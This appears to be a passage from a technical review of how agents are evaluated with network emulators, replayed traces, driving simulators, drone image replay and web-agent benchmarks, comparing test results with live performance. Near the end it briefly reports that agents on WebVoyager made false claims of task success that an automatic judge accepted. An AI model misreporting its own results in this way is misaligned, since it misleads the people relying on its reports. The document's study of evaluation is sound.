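The urban 5G profile asks for a loss rate of 0.001 and a correlation of 0.25. To drop a packet, the emulator needs 0.75*u*<sub>t</sub> + 0.25*x*<sub>t−1</sub> to be below 0.001. Neither term can be negative, so *u*<sub>t</sub> must be below 0.00133 and *x*<sub>t−1</sub> below 0.004. But *x*<sub>t−1</sub> is itself a mixture, and it can be that low only if the random number before was below 0.0053 and the result before that was below 0.016. The same reasoning applies further back:

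| Random number for | Must be below |
|---|---|
| This packet | 0.00133 |
| One packet earlier | 0.00533 |
| Two earlier | 0.0213 |
| Three earlier | 0.0853 |
| Four earlier | 0.341 |

The random numbers are independent, so the chance that all five are low enough is the product of these limits, about 4 in a billion. The profile's stated loss rate is 1 in 1,000, or a million in a billion. Bouazizi ran the algorithm for 10 million draws with these settings and found no losses. With the correlation set to zero, there were 10,074 losses, close to the 10,000 expected. Several other profiles, including good Wi-Fi and both satellite profiles, also produced no losses. Real packets can still be lost elsewhere, for instance when a queue overflows.

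For the cell-edge and congested profiles, the testbed uses a model in which the link switches between a good state, where every packet arrives, and a bad state, where none does. If *p* is the chance of moving from good to bad at each packet and *r* the chance of moving back, the long-run loss rate is

$$L=\frac{p}{p+r}$$

and the average burst lasts 1/*r* packets. The testbed's code took the loss rate written in the profile and used it as *p*. For the cell edge, *p* is 1% and *r* is 35%, so the loss rate is 0.01/0.36, or 2.8%. To get the 1% that the profile names with bursts of the same length, *p* would have to be about 0.35%. The congested profile names 3% and produces 7.0%. An earlier version of the code passed on only the first number, and ATEME measured losses of about 1% under that version. The name "cell edge" has therefore stood for different conditions at different times, and the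 available records do not show which version of the code produced every result.

The cell-edge profile specifies ten times as much packet loss as the urban 5G profile. In the emulator, the cell-edge profile lost nearly 3% of packets and the urban 5G profile lost almost none. Comparing two refund agents under the same profile would still be fair, since both would meet the same faulty conditions. But the shop could not conclude that its agent tolerates 0.1% loss if the emulator never dropped a packet. Testers can avoid this mistake by measuring the delay, loss and order of packets leaving the emulator and reporting those figures with the result.

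One set of tests in the 3GPP study avoids both faults in the loss settings, because the emulator drops each packet independently of the others. Two models answered 125 multiple-choice questions about videos while the emulator removed a growing share of the video data. Up to 10% loss, neither model's score changed by more than three answers. At 30%, both scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Bouazizi warns that little can be concluded from this about losses in bursts, which could remove several neighbouring parts of a video at once. The study leaves tests with recorded loss to future work, so it does not yet show how scripted and recorded conditions compare.

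### Fitting a profile to a real path

A tester can also choose the settings by measuring a real connection. *Pantheon* (Yan, Ma and colleagues, 2018) did this for congestion control, the part of a network program that decides how fast to send data. The system it describes, also called Pantheon, regularly ran about a dozen congestion-control programs between computers in the Americas, Asia and Europe.

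Live results changed quickly. When the researchers repeated a test after two days on a mobile connection from Brazil to Colombia, a program named Vegas sent 23% less data per second, but its delay had fallen by more than half. Two other programs, whose results had clearly differed in the first test, were indistinguishable in the second. The best program also depended on the location and the direction the data travelled. Pantheon therefore ran all the programs in turn, in random order, and repeated the cycle up to ten times. The researchers advise that anyone who retests one program also retest the others.

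To get repeatable tests, Yan and colleagues built emulators from Mahimahi components with five settings: the link rate, a constant delay, the size of the queue, a random loss rate, and a switch that makes packets leave at either even or random intervals. They chose the values with an automatic search. The search picks some settings, runs every program in the emulator, and compares the results with those from the real path. One can write the error as

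$$f(x)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{|R_i(x)-R_i|}{R_i}+\frac{|D_i(x)-D_i|}{D_i}\right)$$

where *n* is the number of programs, *R*<sub>i</sub> and *D*<sub>i</sub> are program *i*'s average data rate and its 95th-percentile delay on the real path (the delay that only 5% of packets exceed), and *R*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) and *D*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) are the same figures in an emulator with settings *x*. The search then uses the errors so far to decide which settings to try next. It took about two hours on 30 rented machines for each path.

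The emulators matched the real data rates and delays to within 17% on average. The best match was 12.7%, on a wired path from California to Mexico, and the worst was 25.1%, on a mobile connection in the other direction. For a wired path to China, the researchers added the settings one at a time:

| Settings in the emulator | Error |
|---|---|
| Link rate only | 212% |
| Plus delay | 190% |
| Plus queue size | 32% |
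| Plus random loss | 18% |

Queue size made by far the largest difference, yet the 3GPP profiles do not list it. A long queue holds packets that a short one would drop, so they are delayed instead of lost. On the mobile path to Colombia, random intervals between packets reduced the error from 24% to 13%.

These figures compare the emulator with the measurements used to fit it. The researchers therefore also fitted emulators with one program left out, and predicted that program's results to within about 20%. This second test is the relevant one for a new version, which nobody has run on the real path yet. The emulators also roughly preserved the ranking of the programs, but with errors of this size, they can't reliably separate two programs whose results differ by 10%.

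In another check, Yan and colleagues trained Indigo, a learned congestion controller, entirely in emulators and then ran it on live paths. A version trained on both calibrated and simpler emulators always did at least as well as one trained only on the simpler ones, so the calibrated emulators had evidently captured something useful about real connections. But Pantheon tests only programs that send as much data as they can, usually for 30 seconds. An agent that sends short requests and waits for replies uses a connection very differently.

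### Real viewers and learned video controllers

The Puffer trial compared video controllers on a public website that streams live television. Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020) report in *Learning in situ* that the site streamed 38.6 years of video to 63,508 registered users over about a year. The main comparison covers 637,189 streams from eight months of 2019. The site randomly assigned each session to one of five controllers, and viewers did not know which one they had.

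The site divides each programme into chunks of about two seconds and stores ten versions of every chunk, at different qualities. The controller picks a version of the next chunk while the viewer watches chunks that have already arrived. Higher quality means a larger file. If the file takes longer to arrive than the reserve of video lasts, the picture stops. The results were as follows, with picture quality measured by comparing each compressed chunk with the original:

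| Controller | How it decides | Time stalled | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBA | Simple rule based on the video in reserve | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
| MPC-HM | Plans ahead from recent download speeds | 0.22% | 16.61 dB |
| RobustMPC-HM | Plans ahead more cautiously | 0.12% | 16.01 dB |
| Pensieve | Neural network trained in simulation on recorded speeds | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |
| Fugu | Plans ahead with a predictor trained on Puffer's own data | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |

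Earlier studies reported gains of 10% to 15% for the planning method behind MPC-HM and 12% to 25% for Pensieve, based on recorded traces or on live experiments that lasted hours or days. On Puffer, neither had a clear advantage over BBA, a simple rule that researchers often use as an easy baseline. Pensieve stalled slightly less than BBA, but the difference was well within the margin of error, which was 13% to 21% of each controller's stall rate.

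The comparison is a little unfair to Pensieve, which aims for a high data rate, while the other controllers aim for picture quality. The researchers could not change this, and it may account for some of Pensieve's lower quality score. MPC-HM does aim for picture quality, but it did no better than BBA overall, with slightly better pictures and slightly more stalls.

Yan and colleagues attribute the disappointing results partly to rare, extreme conditions that a modest set of recordings is likely to miss. Only 4% of streams stalled, and slow connections made up 14% of the viewing time but 83% of the stalls. When the researchers retrained one of the controllers on speeds recorded at Puffer itself, its results stayed about the same, so a lack of representative recordings cannot be the whole explanation. They argue that even with representative traces, imitating the variety of Internet connections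 takes more than replaying recorded speeds.

Fugu also learns from recordings, but it does not need to replay them. Its neural network is trained on records of past chunks to predict how long a chunk of a given size will take in the current state of the connection. The network returns a range of possible times with a probability for each, which an ordinary planning program then uses. When the researchers replaced this range with a single best guess, the video stalled five times as much.

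The researchers retrained Fugu every day in case its data went out of date, but versions up to 11 months old did just as well. In Pantheon, by contrast, results changed within two days, probably because it followed single connections, while Fugu learned a general relationship from many thousands of them. A shop might likewise still learn from last year's recordings how payment delays affect refunds, even though the delays on any particular day are different.

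A live trial can also measure how viewers respond. Viewers with Fugu stayed on the site 5% to 9% longer on average, and the whole difference came from the small share of sessions that lasted more than three hours. The researchers could not explain this effect. Replaying a trace could not have revealed it, because a replay involves no viewers.

### Correcting a trace for the controller that produced it

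Alomar and colleagues used later data from Puffer to test CausalSim, their method for correcting recorded download speeds that depend partly on the old controller's choices. In an ordinary simulator, the reserve of video changes according to

$$b_{t+1}=\max\!\left(0,\;b_t-\frac{s_t}{c_t}\right)+T$$

where *b*<sub>t</sub> is the reserve in seconds, *s*<sub>t</sub> the size of the chunk, *c*<sub>t</sub> the recorded speed and *T* the length of the chunk.

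Suppose the old controller asked for small chunks, and each one finished downloading before the connection got beyond 2 Mbit/s. A new controller asks for a chunk of 8 megabits with 3 seconds of video in reserve. The simulator divides 8 by 2, gets a download time of 4 seconds and predicts the picture will stop for 1 second. But if the connection speeds up during the larger download and averages 4 Mbit/s, the chunk arrives in 2 seconds and the picture never stops.

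The same bias appeared in the Puffer data. The researchers used sessions that had run under one controller, BOLA2, to predict how much video another, BBA, would buffer. Because Puffer assigns sessions to controllers at random, they could compare the prediction with sessions that had actually used BBA. The predicted buffer levels were closer to those in the BOLA2 sessions than to those in the BBA sessions.

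CausalSim uses the random assignment to correct the speeds. In the simplest case, the recorded speed is the product of a hidden condition, such as link capacity, and a factor that depends on chunk size. Suppose one controller always requests large chunks and averages 4 Mbit/s, while another always requests small ones and averages 3 Mbit/s. Random assignment gives both the same mix of connections, so the difference must come from chunk size. If a session recorded 2 Mbit/s with large chunks, the simulator can estimate its speed with small ones as 2 × 3/4 = 1.5 Mbit/s.

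Real controllers vary their choices, so CausalSim uses neural networks. One network estimates the hidden conditions from each recorded speed and choice. A second predicts from this estimate which controller was running. Training adjusts the first network so that the second network's predictions fail, while a third network can still use the estimate to predict what happened next. If the second network does no better than chance, the estimate no longer reflects how the old controller tended to choose.

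To test the method, Alomar and colleagues hid one controller's data, trained CausalSim on the other four, and predicted how much video the hidden controller would hold in reserve. The data covered more than 230,000 sessions on slow connections. The team measured error as the distance between the predicted and actual distributions of the reserve. Predictions for a single session can't be checked this way, because no session ran under two controllers at once. On average, CausalSim's error was 53% lower than the ordinary simulator's and 61% lower than that of a neural network without the correction. The uncorrected network was slightly better in about 30% of cases, where the old and new controllers made similar choices and there was little bias to remove.

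The predicted share of time stalled is easier to interpret:

| Simulator | Error in predicted stall rate |
|---|---|
| CausalSim | 2% to 28% |
| Ordinary replay of recorded speeds | 49% to 68% |
| Neural network without correction | 29% to 187% |

The method assumes that the agent cannot change the hidden conditions, so it would not work for a program that chooses its own route through the network. It also needs a log from a randomised trial of several controllers that behave differently, and a fairly simple relationship between the hidden conditions and the recorded speed. The paper's proof requires at least as many controllers as the number of possible actions multiplied by the number of hidden factors. With ten versions of each chunk and one hidden factor, it would require ten controllers, but the tests used only four for training. The neural version lacks the proof's guarantee, so the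 case for it depends on the test results.

The strongest of those results comes from a live deployment. A controller called BOLA1 had stalled 82% more than BBA on Puffer. The researchers suspected poor settings and used CausalSim to try more than 150 variants of the two controllers in two days. They then ran one new version of BOLA1 on the live site from August to December 2022. A team that relied on ordinary replay would have rejected this version, because the ordinary simulator had predicted that it would stall 1.34 times as much as BBA. It actually stalled about 0.7 times as much, close to CausalSim's prediction of about 0.63. The researchers deployed only one new version, and they do not treat the result as an exact test of CausalSim's figure because the viewers and connections had changed since the original recordings.

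### Repeating a physical test

Emulators and simulators leave out the radio signal, which walls, moving people and neighbouring equipment affect. *AutoLab* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a physical laboratory for wireless networks that researchers can use over the Internet. An experiment consists of two tables. One gives each robot's starting position, and the other lists timed actions, such as moving a robot that carries a wireless device, scanning for signals, changing an access point or starting a data transfer. The laboratory checks the tables before accepting them, and later users can submit the same tables to run the experiment again.

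Robots do not always stop where they should, which would change the signal they receive. AutoLab tracks each robot with cameras and corrects it if it goes off course. Chen and colleagues show this for one large movement error, after which the system returned the robot to its planned route. The laboratory can therefore repeat the actions and positions the tester specifies, but the radio conditions remain live. If a neighbour's equipment causes interference during the second run, the two runs will differ even if the robots follow the same path.

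### Whether the tests ranked programs in the same order

None of these studies ran the same programs under a handwritten profile, a recorded trace and a live trial. Several do compare one kind of substitute with live results:

| Substitute for the live network | Programs compared | Did live results give the same order? |
|---|---|---|
| Pantheon's calibrated emulators | About a dozen congestion-control programs | Roughly |
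| Earlier tests in emulators and simulators | BBA against MPC-HM and Pensieve | No: BBA matched or beat both |
| Ordinary replay of Puffer speeds | BBA against the new BOLA1 | No: reversed on stalls |
| CausalSim on the same data | BBA against the new BOLA1 | Yes on stalls |

A test can let the program affect its own conditions and still give results that don't carry over to live connections. Pantheon's emulators and the emulated tests of Pensieve both allowed this, unlike ordinary replay of speeds, but Pensieve's results did not carry over to Puffer. Pantheon had an easier task. It fitted each emulator to one path and compared the emulator with that path on the same measures, while a video controller on Puffer had to handle tens of thousands of connections that nobody had measured beforehand. Pantheon's results support using a calibrated emulator for a connection the tester already knows,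 such as the one between a shop's server and its payment service. They offer less support for predicting performance across all of the shop's customers.

The size of the gap between two programs also matters. CausalSim correctly predicted that the new BOLA1 would stall less than BBA, where the live difference was about 30%. But it misordered the original BOLA1 and BOLA2, whose stall rates differed by only about 13%.

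## Driving and robot trials: recorded traffic and traffic that reacts

Traffic is harder to replay than a network link because other drivers respond to what a car does. Testers can choose how much of the traffic to replay, and that choice can change which system looks best.

### From the recorded path to traffic that reacts

nuPlan is a simulator built on 1,300 hours of recorded real driving. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, used its three tests to compare planners, the part of a driving system that decides where the car goes next.

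In the open-loop test, nuPlan replays everything, including the car. The planner predicts the car's path over the next eight seconds and scores well if the prediction is close to the path the human driver took.

In the first closed-loop test, the planner drives the car for 15 seconds while all other road users follow their recorded paths without reacting to the car. The score depends on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort.

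In the second closed-loop test, the other vehicles react. Each follows a rule called the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets its acceleration to

$$\text{acceleration}=a\,\bigl[\,1-(v/v_0)^{\delta}-(s^*/s)^{2}\,\bigr]$$

where *v* is the vehicle's speed, *v*₀ its target speed, *s* the distance to the vehicle ahead, *s*\* a safety margin, and *a* and δ are constants. Suppose *a* is 1 m/s² and a slow-moving car is well below its target speed, so that the middle term is close to zero. If the gap shrinks to half the safety margin, the last term is 4 and the car brakes at about 3 m/s².

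### A car that brakes two seconds early

Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) with another car 20 metres behind it. In the recording, the first driver brakes at 3 m/s² for a fallen branch. The second driver reacts one second later, brakes equally hard, and stops 5 metres behind.

A new driving system notices the branch sooner and starts braking two seconds earlier. A real driver behind it would again react after about a second and stop 5 metres behind. The recorded driver still brakes at the recorded time, which is now three seconds after the tested car starts braking. The recorded car spends those three seconds at full speed, so it travels 3 × 15 = 45 metres further than the tested car before stopping, but the gap was only 20 metres. About 3.7 seconds after the tested car starts braking, the recorded car reaches it, drives through it, and stops with its front bumper 25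 metres past the tested car's rear bumper.

The three nuPlan tests would score this cautious manoeuvre differently. The open-loop test would count it as a prediction error, because the planned path stops 30 metres short of the human's. With recorded cars, the manoeuvre causes a collision that would not happen on a real road. With reactive cars, the car behind slows down and there is no collision. A tester could ignore all collisions from behind, but then a system that brakes hard for no reason would never lose points for the crashes it causes.

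Dauner and colleagues describe recorded traffic as excessively aggressive for this reason. They describe IDM traffic as unrealistically passive because the simulated cars stick to the centre of their lanes. They also found that objects can suddenly appear in front of the tested car if it gets ahead of where the recorded car was.

They ran the planners on 1,118 recorded scenes, with scores from 0 to 100:

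| Planner | Open-loop | Among recorded cars | Among reactive cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PDM-Open (learned, takes no account of other vehicles) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM (the simple rule above) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (simulates 15 options and picks the best) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (PDM-Closed with a learned correction) | 84 | 93 | 92 |
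| The human's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

Among the planners, PDM-Open has the highest open-loop score even though it gets no information about other vehicles, only the car's own motion and the centre line of its route. When it drives, small errors build up and can take the car off the road. The IDM planner shows the opposite pattern. In one scene it took a different lane from the human and drove safely, so its open-loop score was poor and its closed-loop score was good.

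The open-loop score can depend very little on how the car drives. nuPlan's steering program uses only the first two seconds of each plan before the planner makes a new one. In PDM-Hybrid, Dauner and colleagues left those two seconds of PDM-Closed's plan unchanged and had a learned model adjust the rest to look more like human driving. The open-loop score rose from 42 to 84, although the car drove exactly as before. When they adjusted the first two seconds as well, the open-loop score rose to 87, but the score among reactive cars fell to 58.

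Switching from recorded to reactive cars changed no planner's score by more than four points. In these short scenes, planners' scores depended much more on whether they had to deal with the consequences of their own errors than on whether other cars responded to them. An average over 1,118 scenes can still hide a few cases like the early braking, and both kinds of traffic could be unrealistic in ways that favour the same planners. nuPlan's paper, *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), warns that the IDM planner may have an unfair advantage among cars that follow a similar rule. That advantage cannot explain much of its score here, since it did almost as well among recorded cars.

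The human driver's path scored 14 points lower among reactive cars than among recorded ones. The driver had responded to the recorded cars, and the IDM cars move differently, so the path probably no longer fitted the traffic. Even among recorded cars, the path scored 94 rather than 100, partly because nuPlan's steering program sometimes drifts from the path it is given.

### Accurate predictions and bad driving

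nuPlan gives planners the exact positions of other road users, but the mismatch also affects systems that drive from camera images. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 neural networks to steer in CARLA, a driving simulator with artificial towns. They measured how closely each network predicted an expert's steering on recorded images, then let it drive 25 routes in a town it had not seen. They tested each network at several stages of training and concentrated on the half with the smallest prediction errors.

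The correlation between prediction error and the share of routes completed was 0.39 in absolute value when the recordings came from a single forward-facing camera. Adding images from cameras pointing 30 degrees to either side raised it to 0.77. The side cameras show roughly what a car would see after turning away from the expert's path, so their images test whether the network can correct its course.

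The first correlation is weak partly because of the study's design. Dropping the networks with the largest errors narrows the range, which tends to lower a correlation, and a success rate measured over 25 routes is noisy. But these problems can't explain most of the difference, because the three-camera comparison had similar limits and gave a much higher correlation.

In one pair of networks with similar average errors, one completed most of its routes and the other crashed on every one. The second usually turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. Such brief errors hardly affect an average over hours of recorded driving, but one is enough to end a trip. The share of moments when the steering was off by more than a set proportion correctly identified the best-driving network in 10 of 12 comparisons, against 6 of 12 for the usual squared error. Codevilla and colleagues expect the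 weak correlation between average error and driving quality to hold on real roads, though their exact figures may not.

Recordings of easy driving also make it hard to tell whether a system uses its cameras. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) examined nuScenes, a widely used set of real recordings in which the car goes straight in 73.9% of the material. An earlier model, AD-MLP, had matched the best systems using only the car's own motion and its past path. Li and colleagues removed the past path because a human driver had produced it. Their version, a small network called Ego-MLP, received only the car's speed, acceleration and turning angle, plus a command such as "turn left". It predicted the human's path with an average error of 0.35 metres, compared with 0.37 and 0.46 metres for VAD and UniAD, two well-known systems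 that also use cameras.

They then replaced all of VAD's camera images with blank ones. The system could no longer detect anything, but its average error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they kept the images and halved the speed reported to the system, the error rose to 3.19 metres. On these recordings, VAD was mostly continuing the car's current motion.

The ranking changed when Li and colleagues used a new measure, how often a predicted path ran into the edge of the road. This happened in 2.93% of cases for Ego-MLP, 2.47% for VAD and 1.59% for UniAD. They also found that an optional step in UniAD, which adjusts its path to avoid other road users, cut predicted collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised contact with the road's edge from 1.72% to 7.83%.

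In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested more varied city manoeuvres in simulation and found an even weaker correlation between offline scores and driving performance than earlier studies had. An offline measure based on the model's uncertainty improved the correlation by over 13% compared with previous measures.

Open-loop tests seem to work better for a single component. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) tested 16 object detectors, the programs that locate cars and people around the vehicle, by running each in the same driving system in CARLA. All the scores from recorded data correlated strongly with how well the system drove. This may be because a detector has a correct answer at every moment, while a planner may have several good options. The paper recommends these scores for rough comparisons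 and quick tests of ideas.

### Four seconds of driving from a real image

Closed-loop tests of camera-based systems need new images whenever the car leaves its recorded path. *NAVSIM* (2024) avoids this by asking the system for only one decision. The system receives real camera images and plans four seconds of driving. A simple simulator then carries out the whole plan on a map, while other road users follow their recorded paths. The system gets no new images and cannot change its mind. The score is

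$$\text{PDMS}=NC\times DAC\times\frac{5\,EP+5\,TTC+2\,C}{12}$$

where *NC* is normally 0 after a collision and 1 otherwise, *DAC* is 0 if the car leaves the road and 1 otherwise, *EP* measures progress, *TTC* the safety margin to other vehicles and *C* comfort. A safe and comfortable plan that makes 80% of the possible progress scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or about 0.92. If it hits another car, it scores 0.

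NAVSIM ignores some collisions as not the tested car's fault, such as those that happen while that car is standing still. In the braking example, the tested car would still be moving at about 4 metres per second when the recorded car reached it, so that exception would not apply. The short time limit reduces the number of such collisions, but this one would happen just before the limit.

The benchmark also removes easy scenes, which addresses the weakness that Li and colleagues found. On the full set of recordings, a car that keeps its speed and direction scores 79%, against 91% for the human driver. On the filtered set, the car scores 22% and the human scores 95%. The best systems have since come close to the human score. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports 94.6% for its strongest version, which leaves little room to tell good systems apart.

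In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues add a second round that tests whether a system can recover from its own errors. Before any test, they create images of what the car would see from positions near where the human driver ended up after four seconds. The positions are 0.5 metres apart sideways, up to 2 metres on each side, and 5 metres apart along the road. They make the images with 3D Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a scene from photographs as a cloud of soft coloured blobs that can be viewed from new angles.

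The system first plans from the real images, and then again from each of the artificial ones. The second-round scores count more if their starting position is close to where the first plan ended:

$$w_i=\exp\left(-\frac{d_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here *d*<sub>i</sub> is that distance and σ² is 0.1. If the first plan ends at one of the positions, that position has a weight of 1, its neighbours half a metre to each side have 0.29, and the next ones have 0.007. After the weights are scaled to sum to 1, the nearest position contributes about 63% of the second-round score and its two neighbours 18% each. The final score is the product of the two rounds' scores, so a system with 0.9 in the first and 0.6 in the second gets 0.54. Other vehicles follow the IDM rule in both rounds, so a car behind a system that brakes early would slow down.

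To check the method, Cao and colleagues compared it with nuPlan's closed-loop test on 83 planners:

| Test | Correlation with nuPlan's closed-loop score | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| One round, as in NAVSIM | 0.83 | About 70% |
| Two rounds (pseudo-simulation) | 0.89 | About 80% |

By contrast, nuPlan's open-loop score and the average distance from the human's path had almost no correlation with closed-loop results, so both newer tests predict nuPlan's closed-loop score much better. But the 83 planners include very crude ones, such as ones that keep a constant speed, and a wide range of quality makes a high correlation easier to reach. The tests will probably be less helpful to a team choosing between two similar versions.

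The comparison also leaves out camera images, the hardest part to simulate. The planners received exact positions and maps instead, so the correlation does not show whether the artificial images are realistic enough. nuPlan's reactive cars follow the same IDM rule, so agreement between the two tests cannot show that either predicts how people would respond.

### Simulated people, rebuilt crashes and test tracks

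Dauner and colleagues call for more realistic reactive traffic. One approach is to train a model on recorded driving to predict how each road user moves in response to the others. A fair test of the model runs each scene many times and checks whether near misses and different speeds and gaps between cars occur about as often as in the recordings. Measuring the model's distance from the recorded paths would repeat the mistake of open-loop scoring, since a real driver might reasonably have done something else. A model that passes the fairer test could still respond wrongly to a car that behaves unlike any human driver, because the recordings contain few examples of such behavior.

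The same uncertainty affects crash reconstructions, in which a developer rebuilds a real crash and replaces one of the drivers with its own software. Suppose one driver ran a red light and hit another. If the software replaces the first driver, it prevents the crash just by obeying the light. Replacing the second driver is a harder test, because the software has to notice the other car and avoid it. Replaying the first driver's path is reasonable if that driver never saw the other car, but not if they braked or swerved at the last moment in response to it. Either way, the test covers only crashes that human drivers had, so it cannot reveal new kinds of crash that the software would cause or establish that the software is safer overall. If the developer also chose the crashes and built the simulation, outsiders need access to both to check the result.

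On a test track, a tester can script a manoeuvre with real vehicles, such as a car cutting in 15 metres ahead at a set speed, and repeat it at 12 and 10 metres to find where the system fails. Unlike a simulation, the test uses real tyres, brakes and sensors. But the other car follows its script, so, like a recorded car, it does not react to the car being tested. Track tests also cannot show how often drivers cut in that closely, though recordings can if they cover enough driving. On public roads, other drivers do react, but a dangerous cut-in may take a very long time to occur.

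### Comparing simulations with real driving

Several studies from 2026 compare parts of a simulation with recordings or road tests. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), which adapts published driving models to real vehicles, tests the models in a simulator where a neural network generates the camera images and other road users follow recorded paths. When the simulated car followed the human driver's recorded path, it completed all 90 test events. When given both original images and simulated versions of them, the planner made the same decision to go or stop for 99.0% of the pairs, and its four-second plans ended a median of 0.15 metres apart.

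These checks make it unlikely that poor images cause the failures seen in the simulator. They provide much less evidence about the recorded traffic, because the human's path necessarily fits the traffic it was recorded with. A system that brakes earlier than the human did would still have the problem described above. Starting each simulation only 1.2 seconds before the event limits how far the system can stray from the recording by the time the event occurs.

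*Cam2Sim* (2026) ran the same driving system on a real road, in an ordinary simulator, and in a simulator with images reconstructed from real recordings. The system completed all three runs on the road and all three with reconstructed images, but failed all three in the ordinary simulator. A team that used only the ordinary simulator would have rejected a system that could drive the route. The paper calls these results preliminary, and three runs per setting on one system are too few to estimate how often ordinary simulators fail systems that work on the road.

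Replaying the recorded path can also show whether a reconstruction is usable. *Dash2Sim* (2026), which turns dashcam videos into simulated scenes, replayed the original car's path among the recorded traffic and kept 2,201 scenes that scored above 90. If the original path leads to a collision, the positions in the reconstruction are probably wrong. But a low score doesn't prove an error, since the recorded paths in a set of hard nuPlan scenes score only 85.

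Comparing a simulator with the road also requires a system that has driven in both. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Motion Control* (2026) compares simulated laps with recorded real laps by a racing team's software, using the same settings in both. The simulator can also run Autoware, another driving system, but the researchers could not include it because they had no real laps to compare. A new version of any system likewise has no road data to compare before its first road test. The survey *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) notes that the "real" reference in such comparisons may itself combine real and simulated parts.

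None of these studies ranks several driving systems both in log replay and on public roads. They provide stronger evidence for claims about images and vehicle motion than for claims about how other drivers respond.

### A drone that chooses which images to process

Replay works much better when an agent's choices do not affect its surroundings. *EmbodiedIntentBench* (Bhattacharjya, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests programs that look for people in drone images. The drone's flight path is fixed, and the program chooses only which image-recognition model to use and, in some tests, whether to run it on the drone or on a remote server. The images are exogenous, because the camera would have taken the same ones whatever the program chose.

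The choice does affect which images the program gets to process. While a model is working, new images arrive and the program skips them. If it starts on image *i* and finishes at time *f*<sub>i</sub>, the next image it can use is

$$j=\min\{k>i\mid t_k\ge f_i\}$$

where *t*<sub>k</sub> is the time of image *k*. In a warehouse test, the camera took an image every two seconds, and the most thorough setup needed 6.91 seconds for each. If it started at 0 seconds, it missed the images at 2, 4 and 6 and continued with the one at 8.

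When the researchers gave this setup every image, it found 87.5% of the visible people, more than any other setup. But it completed only 1 of 16 missions. To complete a mission, a setup had to sight each person several times, report on time and finish with enough battery. A faster setup found 80.7% of the people and completed 14 missions. A test that scored each image separately would have ranked the slower setup higher.

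In another set of tests, Bhattacharjya and colleagues let every program process every image, including those it would otherwise have skipped. Successful runs rose from 218 to 255 out of 648. Two programs also switched order, with one going from 41 to 45 successes out of 72 and the other from 38 to 48. These gaps are small and all 72 conditions reuse the same six recordings, so the reversal is weak evidence about which program is better. The overall rise in successes is a clearer reason to replay the timing along with the images.

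The researchers also ran one recognition model on a real onboard computer, with the images arriving at their original pace. It processed the same images as the replay in all six runs on the graphics processor and in four of six on the main processor. The replay's timing was therefore close to the device's, though not always exact.

The recordings come from simulated flights, so even a perfect replay reproduces a simulation. Bhattacharjya and colleagues describe their results as controlled comparisons, "not independent robotic deployments", and exclude navigation and control of the drone from their claims. If a drone turned back for a closer look at a possible survivor, it would need images that its recording does not contain.

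## Web and service agents: frozen sites, scripted users and live services

Websites are harder to replay than a drone's camera images, because most of what an agent sees depends on what it clicked before. Suppose the shop has an agent that files claims for lost parcels on a courier's website. The shop could test it on pages saved while an employee filed a claim, on a working copy of the site, or on the real site. Researchers have tested web agents in all three ways. They have also compared simulated customers with real people for agents that talk to customers.

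### Saved pages, working copies and live sites

*Mind2Web* (2023) stores snapshots of the web pages people visited while carrying out tasks such as booking a hotel. The test is open-loop, because the agent has to choose the recorded action at each step and then sees the next recorded page. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) object that agents cannot explore the site beyond the recorded path. Agents can also lose points for harmless differences. For example, the agent in *ScribeAgent* (2024) clicks on a text box before typing, while the recorded answer is to type immediately.

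WebArena is a closed-loop test that uses working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a software-development site and others, which researchers host themselves and can reset. According to *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026), the benchmark has 812 tasks, and its grading program either compares the agent's answer with a reference or inspects the final state of the site. The main drawback is limited variety, since a full copy of a modern website is difficult to build. Copies also depend on data that others host. *Web$hell* (2026) left out 23 of the 812 tasks because its researchers could not download the Wikipedia data those tasks need.

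Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They first checked 650 randomly chosen tasks from Mind2Web, then less than two years old, and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference paths. They excluded sites with strong protection against automated visitors. When a task stops working, they plan to replace it with one of similar difficulty. Replacing tasks keeps the benchmark usable, but two agents tested a year apart may face different tasks as well as different pages.

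Other teams have had to shrink live tests further. *SkillWeaver* (2025) used only 57 of the 300 tasks, on four websites, because of cost and because its browser tool could not access every site. For a separate live benchmark, *Web$hell* dropped every question whose source page had become inaccessible or no longer contained the answer, leaving 420.

### The same agents in two settings

The developers of two agents, Browser Use and OpenAI's Operator, reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, an older benchmark. When Xue and colleagues ran both on Online-Mind2Web and had people judge the results, Browser Use succeeded on 30.0% of tasks and Operator on 61.3%.

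The gap arises partly because many WebVoyager tasks are easy. A simple program that only typed a query into Google and opened a result solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, compared with 22% on Online-Mind2Web. Xue and colleagues also removed this shortcut by telling the agents not to use Google. In addition, WebVoyager's automatic judge reads the agent's final message and often accepted false claims of success. Both benchmarks use live websites, so frozen pages do not explain the gap.

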